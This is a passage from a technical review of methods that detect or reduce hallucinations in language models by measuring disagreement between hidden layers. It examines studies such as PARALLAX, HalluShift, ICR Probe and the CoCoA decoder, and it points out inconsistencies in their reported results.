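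ConMLDS starts a third of the way through the layers, so it should miss much of this early change. Scores that cover all layers would include it, and fMLDS would be exposed to the later divergence because it uses the final layer. However, similarity stayed low even in the middle layers when a space was added between a pair of parentheses or between a closing parenthesis and a full stop. Changing the tokens also switched this model's answer between right and wrong in about 6 per cent of the affected problems, on average.

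Tokenizers split rare names more often than common ones, and models also know less about rare names, so the splits could create a systematic bias rather than just add noise. A detector might seem to recognise failed recall when it is responding to names made of several tokens. Researchers could reduce this bias by matching true and false answers on the number of tokens in the name and comparing hidden states only at its last token. The *TOKDRIFT* results suggest that the middle layers are a sensible place to make this comparison, but they come from code, and nobody seems to have tested the correction on names in ordinary prose.

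## How well layer disagreement detects hallucinations

A detector can use layer disagreement through a fixed score or a trained classifier. A fixed score, such as ConMLDS, uses a formula chosen in advance to turn the hidden states into one number, and a high number counts as a warning. A trained classifier takes many measurements of how the layers differ and learns from labelled answers which patterns go with errors. If disagreement is a sign of hallucination, a fixed score should work. A classifier could work even if it isn't, because it can learn that low disagreement is the warning sign or that only certain layers matter.

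Nobody appears to have published an AUROC for ConMLDS or fMLDS alone. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) came closest. It tested 22 detection methods on six datasets with Llama-3.3-70B, and a handful of those methods on two of the datasets with eleven other open-weight models. The 12 models have 3.8 to 72 billion parameters.

### Answers in the prompt

In four of the datasets (HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of questions about legal cases), the researchers feed the model text that already contains a correct answer and a hallucinated one, so the detector judges answers the model didn't write. A detector can then succeed by picking up differences in wording. For example, if a dataset's false answers were mostly full sentences and its true ones single names, the detector would only need to recognise full sentences.

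To measure how well wording alone identifies hallucinations, Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a baseline that doesn't use the model's internal states. It turns each answer into a list of word counts, gives rare words more weight, and takes the cosine between two lists. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

The baseline also has problems. Its printed formula compares the false answer with the correct one, which gives only one number per question and can't rank the two answers, so the program must have computed something else. The formula also uses the reference answer, which a real detector wouldn't have. A second test on HaluEval provides stronger evidence. In that test, the researchers' trained probe scored 0.96 on supplied answers but only 0.62 on answers the model wrote itself.

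In the other two datasets, the model writes freely and its output is labeled afterwards. Human experts labeled RAGTruth, where the model works from supplied documents, and an automated judge labeled HaluBench, which covers questions from several fields. The researchers describe text similarity as useless on both, with a score of about 0.50. But their results table gives 0.77 for HaluBench and has no figure for RAGTruth, so wording may still help detectors on HaluBench.

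The text and the table also conflict on RAGTruth. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on it, and they call it an unsolved benchmark. Their table lists 0.78 for a method that measures how much the hidden states vary across ten sampled answers, and 0.39 for PRISM. If the 0.78 is right, hallucinations in RAGTruth can be detected, but this wouldn't support the case for layer disagreement, because that method compares samples rather than layers. The methods that compare layers, including DoLa, scored between 0.47 and 0.52.

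With this many discrepancies, small differences in the study mean little. Large differences, and ones that recur across the 12 models, deserve more weight.

### One cosine distance between two layers

One of the 22 methods is a fixed disagreement score:

score = 1 − cos(h(0.6L), h(0.85L))

L is the number of layers, and each h is the average of the hidden states over the answer's tokens. In Llama-3.3-70B, the score compares layer 48 with layer 68 of 80. Layer 48 is in the upper part of the middle third and layer 68 is above that third, so the score resembles a single term of fMLDS, except that it uses a late layer instead of the last one.

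Layer disagreement scored 0.43 on TruthfulQA and 0.31 on HaluBench. Flagging answers at random would score about 0.5, so flagging those with high disagreement, as the hypothesis suggests, would have been worse than chance. On both benchmarks, correct answers tended to show more disagreement than hallucinations. In 69 per cent of HaluBench's pairs of a hallucination and a correct answer, the correct answer's hidden state had turned more between the two layers.

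Chance is unlikely to explain the HaluBench result. Half of the 500 examples are hallucinations, and even on a fifth of the examples, a random score would almost never give a result as low as 0.31. The distance therefore does seem to be related to hallucination in these answers, but in the opposite direction from CoCoA's rule. Reversing the score would give 0.69 on HaluBench and 0.57 on TruthfulQA. This fits the *D2HScore* finding that wrong answers change less from layer to layer.

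The reversal doesn't establish a general rule either, because the score was between 0.45 and 0.52 on the other four datasets. The researchers also didn't match true and false answers for length, and averaging hidden states makes long answers look steadier. If HaluBench's false answers are longer, length alone could have reversed the ranking.

### How far this is from HalluShift

Hussain and Kantarcioglu call this single cosine HalluShift, after a method that Dasgupta, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *HALLUSHIFT*, had introduced a year earlier. The original is a trained classifier, and it works quite differently:

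1. For each token of the answer, it compares layers that are two apart, at many depths. It does this for both the hidden states and the attention outputs.
2. It makes each comparison twice, once with cosine similarity and once with the Wasserstein distance. The second treats each vector, after a softmax, as a pile of earth and measures the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other.
3. It averages each measurement over the tokens and adds features of the output probabilities, such as the lowest probability that any token's top choice received.
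4. A small neural network, trained on labelled answers, turns all these numbers into a score between 0 and 1.

With LLaMA-2-7B on TruthfulQA, the full method had an AUROC of 0.90. The cosine similarities alone gave 0.81, the Wasserstein distances alone 0.82, and the two together 0.85. Most of the gain from 0.85 to 0.90 came from the output probabilities.

The single cosine therefore isn't a fair replication of HalluShift. It makes one comparison instead of many, leaves out the probabilities, and isn't trained on labelled answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu mention a rerun with official code, but the only formula they give for HalluShift is the single cosine. They also list the HalluShift paper in their references with a different subtitle and mostly different authors.

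The wide gap between the two layers is probably not the main reason for the low score. Dasgupta and colleagues tried gaps of one to eight layers, and the AUROC fell from 0.90 at two layers to 0.81 at eight. Eight of LLaMA-2-7B's 32 layers is a quarter of the stack, the same share as from layer 48 to layer 68 of 80. A classifier could still use comparisons between layers that far apart, at least when it also had the probabilities.

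HalluShift's results also need caution. A program labelled each answer as true or false by how closely its text resembled a reference answer, so a classifier could improve its score by learning about wording. Most of the rival methods used no labelled answers. With LLaMA-3.1-8B, HalluShift scored 0.99 on TriviaQA, where Orgad and colleagues' probe had reached 0.83 with a similar model. A gap that large may come more from the labels than from the method.

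### Differences between layers or the layers themselves

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also trained a detector that measures disagreement in much more detail. They call it DRIFT, but another method has the same name, so it is called the PARALLAX difference probe here. It compares the averaged hidden states at 60, 70, 80 and 85 per cent of the model's depth, which gives six pairs of layers. For each pair, it records the full difference between the two vectors, their cosine similarity and the Euclidean distance between them. This produces 49,164 numbers per answer for Llama-3.3-70B, and a logistic regression learns a weight for each.

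In the key ablation, a second probe receives the same kind of upper-layer states, concatenated, without the differences, cosines or distances that compare layers. If disagreement between layers were what revealed a hallucination, this probe should do worse. The table compares the trained probes with the fixed scores on Llama-3.3-70B.

| Detector | Uses labelled answers | TruthfulQA | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|
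| One cosine distance | No | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Text similarity | Reference answer only | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| PARALLAX difference probe | Yes | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| States placed end to end | Yes | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA (one layer, last token) | Yes | 0.75 | 0.91 |

Averaged over all 12 models, the difference probe scored 0.669 on TruthfulQA and 0.879 on HaluBench, while the probe without differences scored 0.718 and 0.883. The probe without differences scored higher with all 12 models on TruthfulQA and with eight on HaluBench, where the two probes tied on one model. SAPLMA, an older probe that reads only one layer and so can't compare layers, averaged 0.706 and 0.879.

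A line of algebra helps explain this. A linear probe on differences computes terms such as

w · (h(b) − h(a)) = w · h(b) − w · h(a)

and the right-hand side is something a probe on the separate states can compute as well. The reverse isn't true. Suppose one coordinate is 1 at every layer for true answers and 0 at every layer for false ones. The separate states show this at once, but the difference between any two layers is 0 in both cases. Subtracting one layer from another throws away whatever they have in common, and that may include a steady sign of correctness.

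The researchers describe the ablation inconsistently. In one place they say the second probe uses the same layers, but in another they list only three, leaving out the one at 85 per cent. Losing a layer should, if anything, have made the second probe worse, so the inconsistency doesn't support the case for differences. The difference probe's 0.73 on TruthfulQA is also only 0.04 above text similarity, and the researchers treat any gap under 0.05 as a possible effect of wording.

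### Classifiers that read the whole stack

Two other trained detectors give layer comparisons a better result. The first is the classifier by Badash and colleagues, which applies a softmax to each hidden state and computes the KL divergence between every ordered pair of layers. Before learning from this map, the program compresses the large values:

compressed value = 1 − e^(−α × KL)

With α at 1, divergences of 0.1, 1 and 10 become 0.10, 0.63 and very nearly 1, so a few huge values can't outweigh the rest. A set of decision trees then learns to predict from the map whether the answer is correct. The researchers trained one classifier for each dataset and model, and compared it with a linear probe on the hidden states. They measured how well each method ranked the answers, using the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The table shows the KL map's average lead over the probe, in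 percentage points.

| Model | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.80 | +2.86 |
| Qwen3-14B | −1.37 | +0.95 |
| Mistral-7B | −1.72 | +1.35 |

When trained and tested on the same dataset, the map did nearly as well as the probe while using 1,024 numbers instead of 4,096 for the Llama model. When the researchers trained on one dataset and tested on another, the map did slightly better than the probe. Comparing layers cancels some of the effects of a task's specific wording, which might be why the map transfers better.

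The map had a bigger advantage on the Brier score, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from what happened. On new datasets, it led by 21 points for Llama and by about 4 for the other two models. That mostly means the probe's probabilities were badly off. This matters to someone who wants to act on an estimate like "87 per cent likely to be correct", but it matters less for whether disagreement can distinguish true from false.

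The transfer averages mix very different tasks, including answering trivia questions, judging whether a film review is positive, and deciding which person a pronoun refers to. Oddly, in an appendix, a map classifier for Mistral trained on film reviews had an AUPRC of 0.71 on TriviaQA, while one trained on TriviaQA itself had 0.55. Another table in the same paper lists the second figure as 0.46. When results vary this much, an average gain of one to three points is weak evidence.

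Badash and colleagues also looked at which pairs of layers the classifier relied on. For Mistral, pairs of nearby layers mattered most. For Qwen, some widely separated pairs mattered as well, so a formula such as ConMLDS, which uses only neighbouring layers, would leave out more useful information for Qwen than for Mistral. The importance scores don't show whether a larger divergence made the classifier more or less likely to predict a hallucination, so they can't confirm CoCoA's rule even for Mistral.

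The second detector, from Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, looks at the vector that each layer adds to the hidden state. The program measures how far this vector points towards the hidden state of each earlier token, and turns those measurements into shares with a softmax. It then compares the shares with the layer's attention weights:

ICR score = JS(shares of the update, attention weights)

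Suppose attention gives three earlier tokens weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If their shares of the update are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the score is 0.007, and the researchers infer that attention produced most of the update. If the shares are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the score is 0.25, and they infer that the MLP did.

Averaging the score over tokens gives one number per layer. Zhang and colleagues trained a small neural network on these numbers for three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on four datasets. Its AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.84, and it beat all five rival methods in ten of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. SAPLMA scored highest in the other two, both on TriviaQA, the dataset closest to plain factual recall.

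Without any training, the raw ICR score at layer 11 separated hallucinations from correct answers on HaluEval with an AUROC of 0.77. The researchers don't say which model they used, but layer 11 is in the middle third of two of the three models they tested. Among fixed scores, this is some of the best evidence for the middle layers, although HaluEval is also the dataset where an answer's wording reveals the most about whether it is a hallucination.

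The middle layers were also generally the most useful in the trained version. The researchers tested this on Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, by leaving out one third of the layers at a time. Leaving out the middle third hurt detection most on three of the four datasets. On TriviaQA, it lowered the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.72, compared with 0.79 without the early layers and 0.77 without the late ones. On HaluEval, leaving out the late layers hurt detection most.

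However, the ICR score measures something different from disagreement in CoCoA's sense. It depends mainly on where the update points relative to earlier tokens, whereas ConMLDS measures only how far the state turns. The probe can also learn to treat a high score as evidence against hallucination at one layer and as evidence for it at another. The probe's success therefore shows that changes between layers contain useful information, but not that more change means more hallucination.

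Averaging over tokens affects this probe too. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to single tokens, it correctly gave "Vietnam" in a false answer a low chance of being right, 19 per cent. But it gave a blank space after a correct answer an even lower chance, 6 per cent. They conclude that the signal comes from a few key words and that the other tokens are mostly noise.

### Detectors outside their training data

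A trained detector is useful only if it still works on questions unlike those in its training data. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found that several detectors don't, and that one well-known result came largely from how the dataset was put together.

That result is from ReDeEP, which detects hallucinations in answers based on supplied documents. It combines a measure of how strongly certain attention heads draw on the document with the JS divergence between the model's state before and after each MLP. This divergence is a kind of disagreement inside a single layer, and ReDeEP treats a large value as a sign of hallucination. With LLaMA-2-7B, ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.73 on RAGTruth as a whole.

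When Dubanowska and colleagues evaluated RAGTruth's three tasks separately, ReDeEP scored 0.64 on answering questions, 0.58 on summarising and 0.40 on turning structured data into prose. The overall figure can be higher than all three because the model hallucinated more often on some tasks than others. It did so in 86 per cent of the data-to-prose responses, against 52 and 46 per cent for the other two tasks, so a detector can get most of its overall score by recognising the task. The researchers tested a rule that flags every data-to-prose response and nothing else, and its AUROC was 0.71.

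Hidden states make that shortcut very easy. The data-to-prose prompts contain JSON, a text format for data, and a linear probe on LLaMA-2-7B's last layer identified those prompts perfectly.

The researchers then tested detectors they had fitted to RAGTruth on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. ReDeEP, SAPLMA and three other classifiers all scored between 0.48 and 0.55. ReDeEP isn't trained in the usual sense, but someone has to choose its settings for each dataset. On a third dataset, Dolly, it scored 0.62 with settings chosen for Dolly and 0.50 with those chosen for RAGTruth.

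Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that the difference probe sometimes did worse than chance on a dataset it wasn't trained on. It scored 0.73 on HaluBench after training on HaluEval, but 0.33 after training on MedHallu and 0.31 after training on RAGTruth. In the last two cases, the patterns the probe had learned to associate with hallucination were more common in correct answers.

Other researchers report much better transfer. The ICR Probe's AUROC fell by an average of 8.6 per cent on new datasets, compared with 10.2 per cent for SAPLMA, and never went below 0.66. In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B and transferred them between four question sets. Detectors given both the question and the answer had AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.93.

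This detector reads one layer at a time and doesn't compare layers, even though its paper's subtitle mentions "representational inconsistencies". It also works before the model has written anything, with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.87 from the question alone across three models and four datasets. Adding the answer raised the range to 0.76 to 0.94. Since the detector works without an answer, it must be estimating how likely the model is to know the subject. That estimate should transfer well between trivia datasets, since questions about obscure people are hard in all of them.

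This may explain much of the conflict. Bhatnagar and colleagues gave the model no documents, so many errors came from missing knowledge. In RAGTruth and SQuAD, the model is given a passage and an error may come from misreading or ignoring it, so obscurity is a less reliable sign of error. Bhatnagar and colleagues say their method can detect a lack of knowledge but not systematic errors learned from false training data, which would include some associated hallucinations.

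Armstrong and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They found one direction in the hidden states that separated right from wrong answers to school science questions, another for biology questions and a third for TruthfulQA. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, the three directions were nearly perpendicular, with absolute cosines below 0.15. A direction fitted to the science questions helped with related subjects but not with TruthfulQA. If correctness has no common direction, there is little reason to expect a probe trained on one kind of question to work on another.

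A fixed score can't overfit in this way because it doesn't learn from examples. That would be an advantage for ConMLDS. But its designer has to decide beforehand whether high or low disagreement signals a hallucination, and the 0.31 on HaluBench is the result of a choice that was wrong for the data.

### The depth at which detection works best

If recall succeeds or fails in the middle layers, those layers might also be the best place to detect whether an answer is correct. Several researchers trained separate detectors on different layers to find out which depth works best.

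| Study | Model | Best single depth | Depths tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatnagar and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B | Layer 14 of 32 (44%) | All |
| Bhatnagar and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Layer 20 of 28 (71%) | All |
| Bhatnagar and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | Layer 28 of 35 (80%) | All |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Five models, 1 to 8 billion parameters | 56 to 70% | 60 to 90% |
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Llama-3.3-70B | 80 to 85% | 20 to 85% |

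Only LLaMA-2-7B peaks well inside the middle third. Armstrong and colleagues tested nothing shallower than 60 per cent, so their figures give only limited support for the upper edge of that range. (The 56 per cent comes from rounding in a model with 16 layers.) Llama-3.2-1B did best at the shallowest depth they tested, so its true peak could be shallower still.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested a wider range of layers, and their result is the least favourable to the middle layers. On HaluBench, the AUROC rose steadily from 0.74 at 20 per cent of the depth to 0.79 at 40 per cent and 0.90 at 85 per cent. On TruthfulQA, it rose from 0.61 to 0.72 at 80 per cent and then dipped slightly. They tested nothing above 85 per cent, so the AUROC on HaluBench may peak at an even later layer.

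The last layer is usually not the best one for detecting hallucinations. Bhatnagar and colleagues suggest that a network's last few layers discard information about its confidence, because predicting the next token doesn't require it. In these studies, "intermediate" can mean almost any layer before the last, not just the middle third that CoCoA uses.

In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) also found that the best layer for detection was always an intermediate one, but its position varied a good deal between models and datasets. They asked why detection peaks before the last layer and whether a program could find the best layer without trying every one. They turned four possible explanations into rules for choosing a layer.

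| Why an intermediate layer might be best | The rule picks the layer where |
|---|---|
| It holds rich information about meaning | The states of different answers spread over the most directions |
| Its features suit the detection task | A probe learns best, judged by its validation loss or its gradients |
| It compresses redundant information | The path from one token's state to the next turns least |
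| It has a high capacity for information | The states have the highest intrinsic dimension |

None of these rules reliably chose good layers across both question answering and summarising. This is only weak evidence against the explanations themselves, since an explanation can be right even if the number used to represent it is a poor measure.

The fourth rule came closest to what the researchers ended up using. Intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of coordinates that could describe a cloud of points without losing much. A sheet of paper crumpled in a room has an intrinsic dimension of 2, although the room has 3. To estimate it, the program takes one hidden state per answer and finds each state's nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the dimension is d, then

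share of points whose second neighbour is more than μ times as far as the first = μ^(−d)

In two dimensions, the second neighbour is more than 1.5 times as far away as the first for 44 per cent of points. In 20 dimensions, this happens for about 3 points in 10,000. The program can therefore estimate d from the measured distances.

Intrinsic dimension often peaks twice across a transformer's layers, first at an intermediate layer and then, usually to a higher value, near the output. Choosing the layer with the highest value therefore tends to select one that is too late. Wang, Cao and colleagues propose choosing the first peak instead, unless the dimension rises above it within the next few layers. They report that this rule, which needs no labelled answers, consistently found the best layer or one close to it. They interpret the first peak as reflecting abstract meaning and the second as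 reflecting the return of information about particular words as the network prepares to generate text.

This interpretation concerns how the hidden states of many answers are arranged at one layer, and it doesn't imply that neighbouring layers disagree there. A probe could read correctness best at a layer that barely changes each answer's hidden state, and ConMLDS would then record very little disagreement there.

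Detection also depended on which token's hidden state was used. After answering, models often generate more text that is repetitive or off the subject, and the hidden state at the last token then reflects that text. When Wang, Cao and colleagues cut each answer off after its first sentence, every detection method they tried improved.

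## Using layer disagreement to choose between candidate answers

A fairly crude disagreement score can be good enough for a decoder such as CoCoA, which only has to pick the best of several continuations, whereas a detector has to judge each answer on its own. Suppose the right answer to one question scores 0.20 and a wrong one 0.25, while the right answer to another question scores 0.08 and a wrong one 0.12. A decoder that picks the lower score gets both questions right. A detector can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones with a single threshold, because any threshold low enough to flag the wrong answer at 0.12 also flags the right answer at 0.20. Comparing candidates also cancels anything that raises all their scores by the same amount, such as shared grammar. When the disagreement scores are nearly equal, a decoder can fall back on the probability of the text. But it has to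 choose one of the candidates, so it can't help when all of them are false.

Recognising hard questions helps to detect hallucinations, but it doesn't help a decoder choose between answers to the same question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers easy questions correctly 95 per cent of the time and hard ones 5 per cent of the time. Scoring every answer to an easy question 0.95 and every answer to a hard one 0.05 would match these success rates perfectly, but a decoder couldn't use the scores because all answers to the same question would score the same. In the paper's tests on nine models, the confidence measure that best matched success rates was the least useful for choosing between answers.

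In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a score based on how strongly a model prefers its top token. Across five models answering maths and science questions, the score ranked a correct response above an incorrect one 80 per cent of the time when the responses came from different questions, but only 58 per cent of the time when they came from the same question. The overall AUROC was also 0.80, because 99 per cent of the pairs came from different questions. If layer disagreement behaves the same way, neither a high nor a low AUROC in detection would show whether it will help CoCoA.

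### How CoCoA picks a span

CoCoA writes text in four steps:

1. At each position, it lists every token whose probability is at least 0.3 times that of the most probable token. If "Canberra" has 40 per cent, "Sydney" 35 and "the" 5, the cut-off is 12 per cent and only the two cities make the list. When the list has one token, the decoder writes it and moves on.
2. When the list has several tokens, the model continues from each of them to produce a candidate span.
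3. The decoder scores each span by its log probability and its disagreement, using either ConMLDS (between neighbouring middle layers) or fMLDS (between the middle layers and the last).
4. It keeps the span with the highest score and carries on from the end of it.

The method for extending spans comes from an earlier decoder, *DIVER* (Lu, Wang and Zhang, 2024). *DIVER* extends each candidate to the next point where the model's choice of token is uncertain. It then gives all the candidates the same length, set by either the earliest or the latest of these points. If CoCoA keeps this rule, averaging over tokens doesn't favour a longer candidate, although span lengths still vary from one choice to the next.

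The plain version of CoCoA subtracts a penalty from the log probability of the span:

score = log p − α × disagreement

The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. A second version, CoCoA-SIG, multiplies the penalty by the span's self-information, −log p, which is larger for less probable text:

score = log p − (−log p) × α × disagreement = log p × (1 + α × disagreement)

Since log p is negative, a larger multiplier lowers the score. The table works through one choice with invented figures and α at 1.

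| Span | Probability | log p | Disagreement | Plain score | Gated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney" | 40% | −0.916 | 0.30 | −1.216 | −1.191 |
| "Canberra" | 35% | −1.050 | 0.10 | −1.150 | −1.155 |

On probability alone, the decoder would write "Sydney". With either penalty, it writes "Canberra".

The two versions can also choose different spans. Suppose one span has a probability of 60 per cent and a disagreement of 0.50, and another has 40 per cent and 0.05. The plain scores are −1.011 and −0.966, so the less probable span wins. The gated scores are −0.766 and −0.962, so the more probable span wins. Gating reduces the disagreement penalty for high-probability text. Subbalakshmi and colleagues want this because they expect hallucinations mostly near the limit of a model's knowledge, but it would also reduce the penalty for errors that the model assigns a high probability.

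When disagreement scores are small, the gated penalty can change which span is chosen only if the spans' probabilities are close. With α at 1, if a span with a probability of 40 per cent has a disagreement score of 0.12 and its rival scores 0.08, the rival needs a probability of at least 38.7 per cent to be chosen. Probability still matters at very large values of α, where the gated version ranks spans by the product of self-information and disagreement.

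### TruthfulQA

The main test of CoCoA used TruthfulQA, with a prompt that told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. A refusal normally counted as true but uninformative. The table gives the results for greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, and for the gated version of CoCoA with ConMLDS. All figures are percentages.

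| Model | Decoder | True | Informative | True × informative | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Greedy | 66.00 | 57.28 | 37.81 | 13.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CoCoA, α = 0 | 76.25 | 55.40 | 42.24 | 23.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CoCoA, α = 1 | 80.00 | 62.75 | 50.20 | 22.05 |
| Mistral-7B | Greedy | 72.75 | 68.59 | 49.90 | 20.25 |
| Mistral-7B | CoCoA, α = 2.5 | 71.93 | 74.25 | 53.41 | 15.50 |
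| Qwen-2.5-14B | Greedy | 69.00 | 61.87 | 42.69 | 22.50 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | CoCoA, α = 2.5 | 74.50 | 54.00 | 40.23 | 37.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | Greedy | 72.75 | 71.68 | 52.15 | 18.75 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | CoCoA, α = 2.5 | 75.00 | 69.17 | 51.88 | 18.46 |

Subbalakshmi and colleagues describe the product of the true and informative rates as the percentage of answers that are both, but multiplying the rates doesn't count those answers. If 80 per cent are true and 62.75 per cent are informative, the share that is both could be anywhere from 43 to 63 per cent. Calculating the product for answered questions only, then multiplying it by the share of questions answered, gives a better estimate. For Llama, this estimate is about 35 per cent with greedy decoding, 40 with α at 0 and 47 with α at 1, so the improvement remains.

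The row with α at 0 is the most useful one for judging layer disagreement, because it keeps the search over spans but drops the penalty. The search alone raised Llama's product by 4.43 points, and the penalty added another 7.96. More than a third of the gain therefore came from the search rather than from layer disagreement. The researchers report this comparison only for Llama, so the penalty's contribution to Mistral's smaller gain is unknown.

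The search also accounts for Llama's extra refusals, which were slightly more common with α at 0 than with α at 1. This is probably because "I have no comment" is a stock phrase, so its later words are easy to predict from the first. Suppose the model gives the first word of the refusal a probability of 20 per cent and the rest nearly 100, while the words of an ordinary answer have probabilities of 45, 60 and 70 per cent. The whole refusal then has a probability of about 20 per cent and the answer about 19, so the decoder chooses the refusal, although the answer's first word was more than twice as likely. Lu and colleagues avoided this by counting only the first token's log probability, and Llama refused only 4.5 per cent of the questions with their decoder. That decoder also gives higher scores to spans that make the question more predictable, which may have reduced refusals too.

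Refusals rose further with Qwen-2.5-14B, which declined 37 per cent of the questions. Its answers were judged true more often, but with so many refusals its product fell below that of greedy decoding at every setting of α. On the questions it did answer, the product rose from 47.34 to 51.08 per cent. That comparison favours a decoder that refuses more, since the questions it skips are probably the hard ones.

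Subbalakshmi and colleagues say they used all 817 TruthfulQA questions, but most of the truth rates are exact multiples of 0.25 per cent, which suggests they used about 400. With 400 questions, the difference in truth rate between α = 0 and α = 1 is 15 answers. They also compared several values of α on the same questions, which tends to make the best one look better than it is. With α = 10, Llama's product was 44.14 per cent, not far above the result with no penalty.

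DoLa rewards words whose probability rises in the late layers, whereas CoCoA penalises disagreement between layers. With Llama, DoLa reached a product of 44.10 per cent, which also beats greedy decoding. If two nearly opposite rules both improve on the baseline, an improvement on this benchmark is weak evidence that agreement between layers indicates truth.

CoCoA did better on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, where refusals are not an issue. The share of questions on which the best answer received the top score rose for all four models, from 39.41 to 45.04 per cent for Llama and from 45.65 to 52.02 per cent for Mistral (both with α at 1). But the correct answers' combined share of probability fell at the same settings, from 58.84 to 52.83 per cent for Llama. The researchers give no multiple-choice result with α at 0.

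### Questions with passages, summaries and code

On Natural Questions, the models received a passage containing the answer, so the task tested reading more than factual recall. With fMLDS and α at 2.5, Qwen-2.5-14B's exact matches with the reference answer rose from 48.3 to 51.2 per cent. The share of answers that Gemini judged true fell slightly, from 89.78 to 88.99 per cent, so the extra matches may reflect wording closer to the reference. Mistral's exact matches fell at every setting. On NQ-Swap, a version altered to provoke errors, exact matches fell at every setting for Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Qwen's fell the most, from 45.2 to about 41 per cent.

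Summaries improved more consistently. With fMLDS and α at 2.5, the share of Llama's summaries that Gemini judged truthful rose from 72.97 to 74.30 per cent on SAMSum (chat dialogues) and from 73.13 to 76.92 per cent on XSum (news articles). The share of individual claims that the source supports rose from about 0.89 to 0.92 on both datasets. Mistral's ConMLDS results on SAMSum can't be trusted, because all six figures are identical to Llama's, apparently through a copying error.

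On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, CodeLlama-7B's success rate rose from 32.3 to 40.1 per cent. The decoder by Lu and colleagues reached 37.2 per cent when it formed spans the same way, so the search over spans may again explain much of the gain. Subbalakshmi and colleagues also tested GSM8K and say that CoCoA helps with mathematical reasoning, but code and arithmetic are weak tests of recall.

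### The significance test

Subbalakshmi and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to score correct and hallucinated answers supplied by TruthfulQA, and 100 labelled samples from SAMSum. They compared the paired scores with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether one type of answer scores higher more consistently than expected by chance, weighting the difference in each pair by its rank in size. The p-values were below 10⁻²⁴ on TruthfulQA and below 10⁻¹³ on SAMSum.

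The test uses the decoder's full score, with α at 2.5, so it doesn't isolate the effect of disagreement. Suppose a correct answer has a log probability of −5 and a disagreement of 0.12, and a false one has −9 and 0.10. Their scores are −5.30 and −9.25, so the correct answer wins easily even though the layers disagree more about it. If false answers tend to be longer, their length alone could produce the same result. The researchers don't report results with α at 0, which would show how well probability alone separates the answers, or results for ConMLDS and fMLDS without log p, which would show whether disagreement separates them at all.

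Tiny p-values also say little about how well a score works, because they shrink as the number of pairs grows. The effect size, r, corrects for this. It is usually calculated as

r = z / √n

where z is the test statistic and n the number of pairs. On TruthfulQA, r was above 0.36 for every version of the score, which the researchers call a medium effect. With 817 pairs, an r of 0.36 means a z of about 10.3 and a p-value near 10⁻²⁴. With 100 pairs, the same effect would give a p-value of about 0.0003. On SAMSum, r was above 0.85. The distributions of scores for true and false TruthfulQA answers overlap, so a detector using the complete score would still make many mistakes.

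### Which layers the decoder scores

Subbalakshmi and colleagues tested whether the middle layers matter by varying the range of layers that the penalty covers in Llama-3.1-8B, with α fixed at 1.

| Layers scored | True × informative | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| All | 42.79% | 35.37% |
| 10 to 21 | 48.14% | 21.42% |
| 11 to 19 | 45.07% | 21.05% |
| 12 to 18 | 45.30% | 21.05% |
| 13 to 17 | 45.86% | 21.88% |
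| 14 to 16 | 45.92% | 21.18% |

Scoring all the layers did hardly better than using no penalty, which gave 42.24 per cent. The narrower ranges all had nearly the same centre, and the researchers didn't test the lower third or the upper third alone. The results therefore suggest that a limited range works better than the whole stack, but they don't show that the middle is the best place for it. Within the middle, dropping layers 10, 20 and 21 lowered the score by three points, but oddly, dropping more layers after that recovered a little of the loss. On about 400 questions, differences of this size could easily be noise.

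The table also has a labelling problem, which remains in the second version of the paper. The paper says the table shows ConMLDS, but the row for layers 10 to 21 exactly matches the main results for fMLDS. The main result for ConMLDS over those layers is 50.20 per cent, not 48.14. Layers 10 to 21 come out ahead whether the whole table shows fMLDS or only that row is wrong, and in the second case the correct figure would widen their lead. However, it isn't clear which measure the other rows describe.

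The choice between plain and gated penalties is less settled than the paper suggests. With α set to 1, gating raised Llama's product from 47.81 to 50.20 per cent under ConMLDS but lowered it from 49.19 to 48.14 per cent under fMLDS.

### Skipping layers that reverse the prediction

A newer decoder uses disagreement to change the computation instead of choosing between finished spans. Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Decoder Layer Skipping*, call it DeLask. It applies the logit lens at each layer to get a list of word probabilities, p(l), and compares the latest change in that list with the previous one:

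change(l) = p(l) − p(l−1)

drift(l) = cos(change(l), change(l−1))

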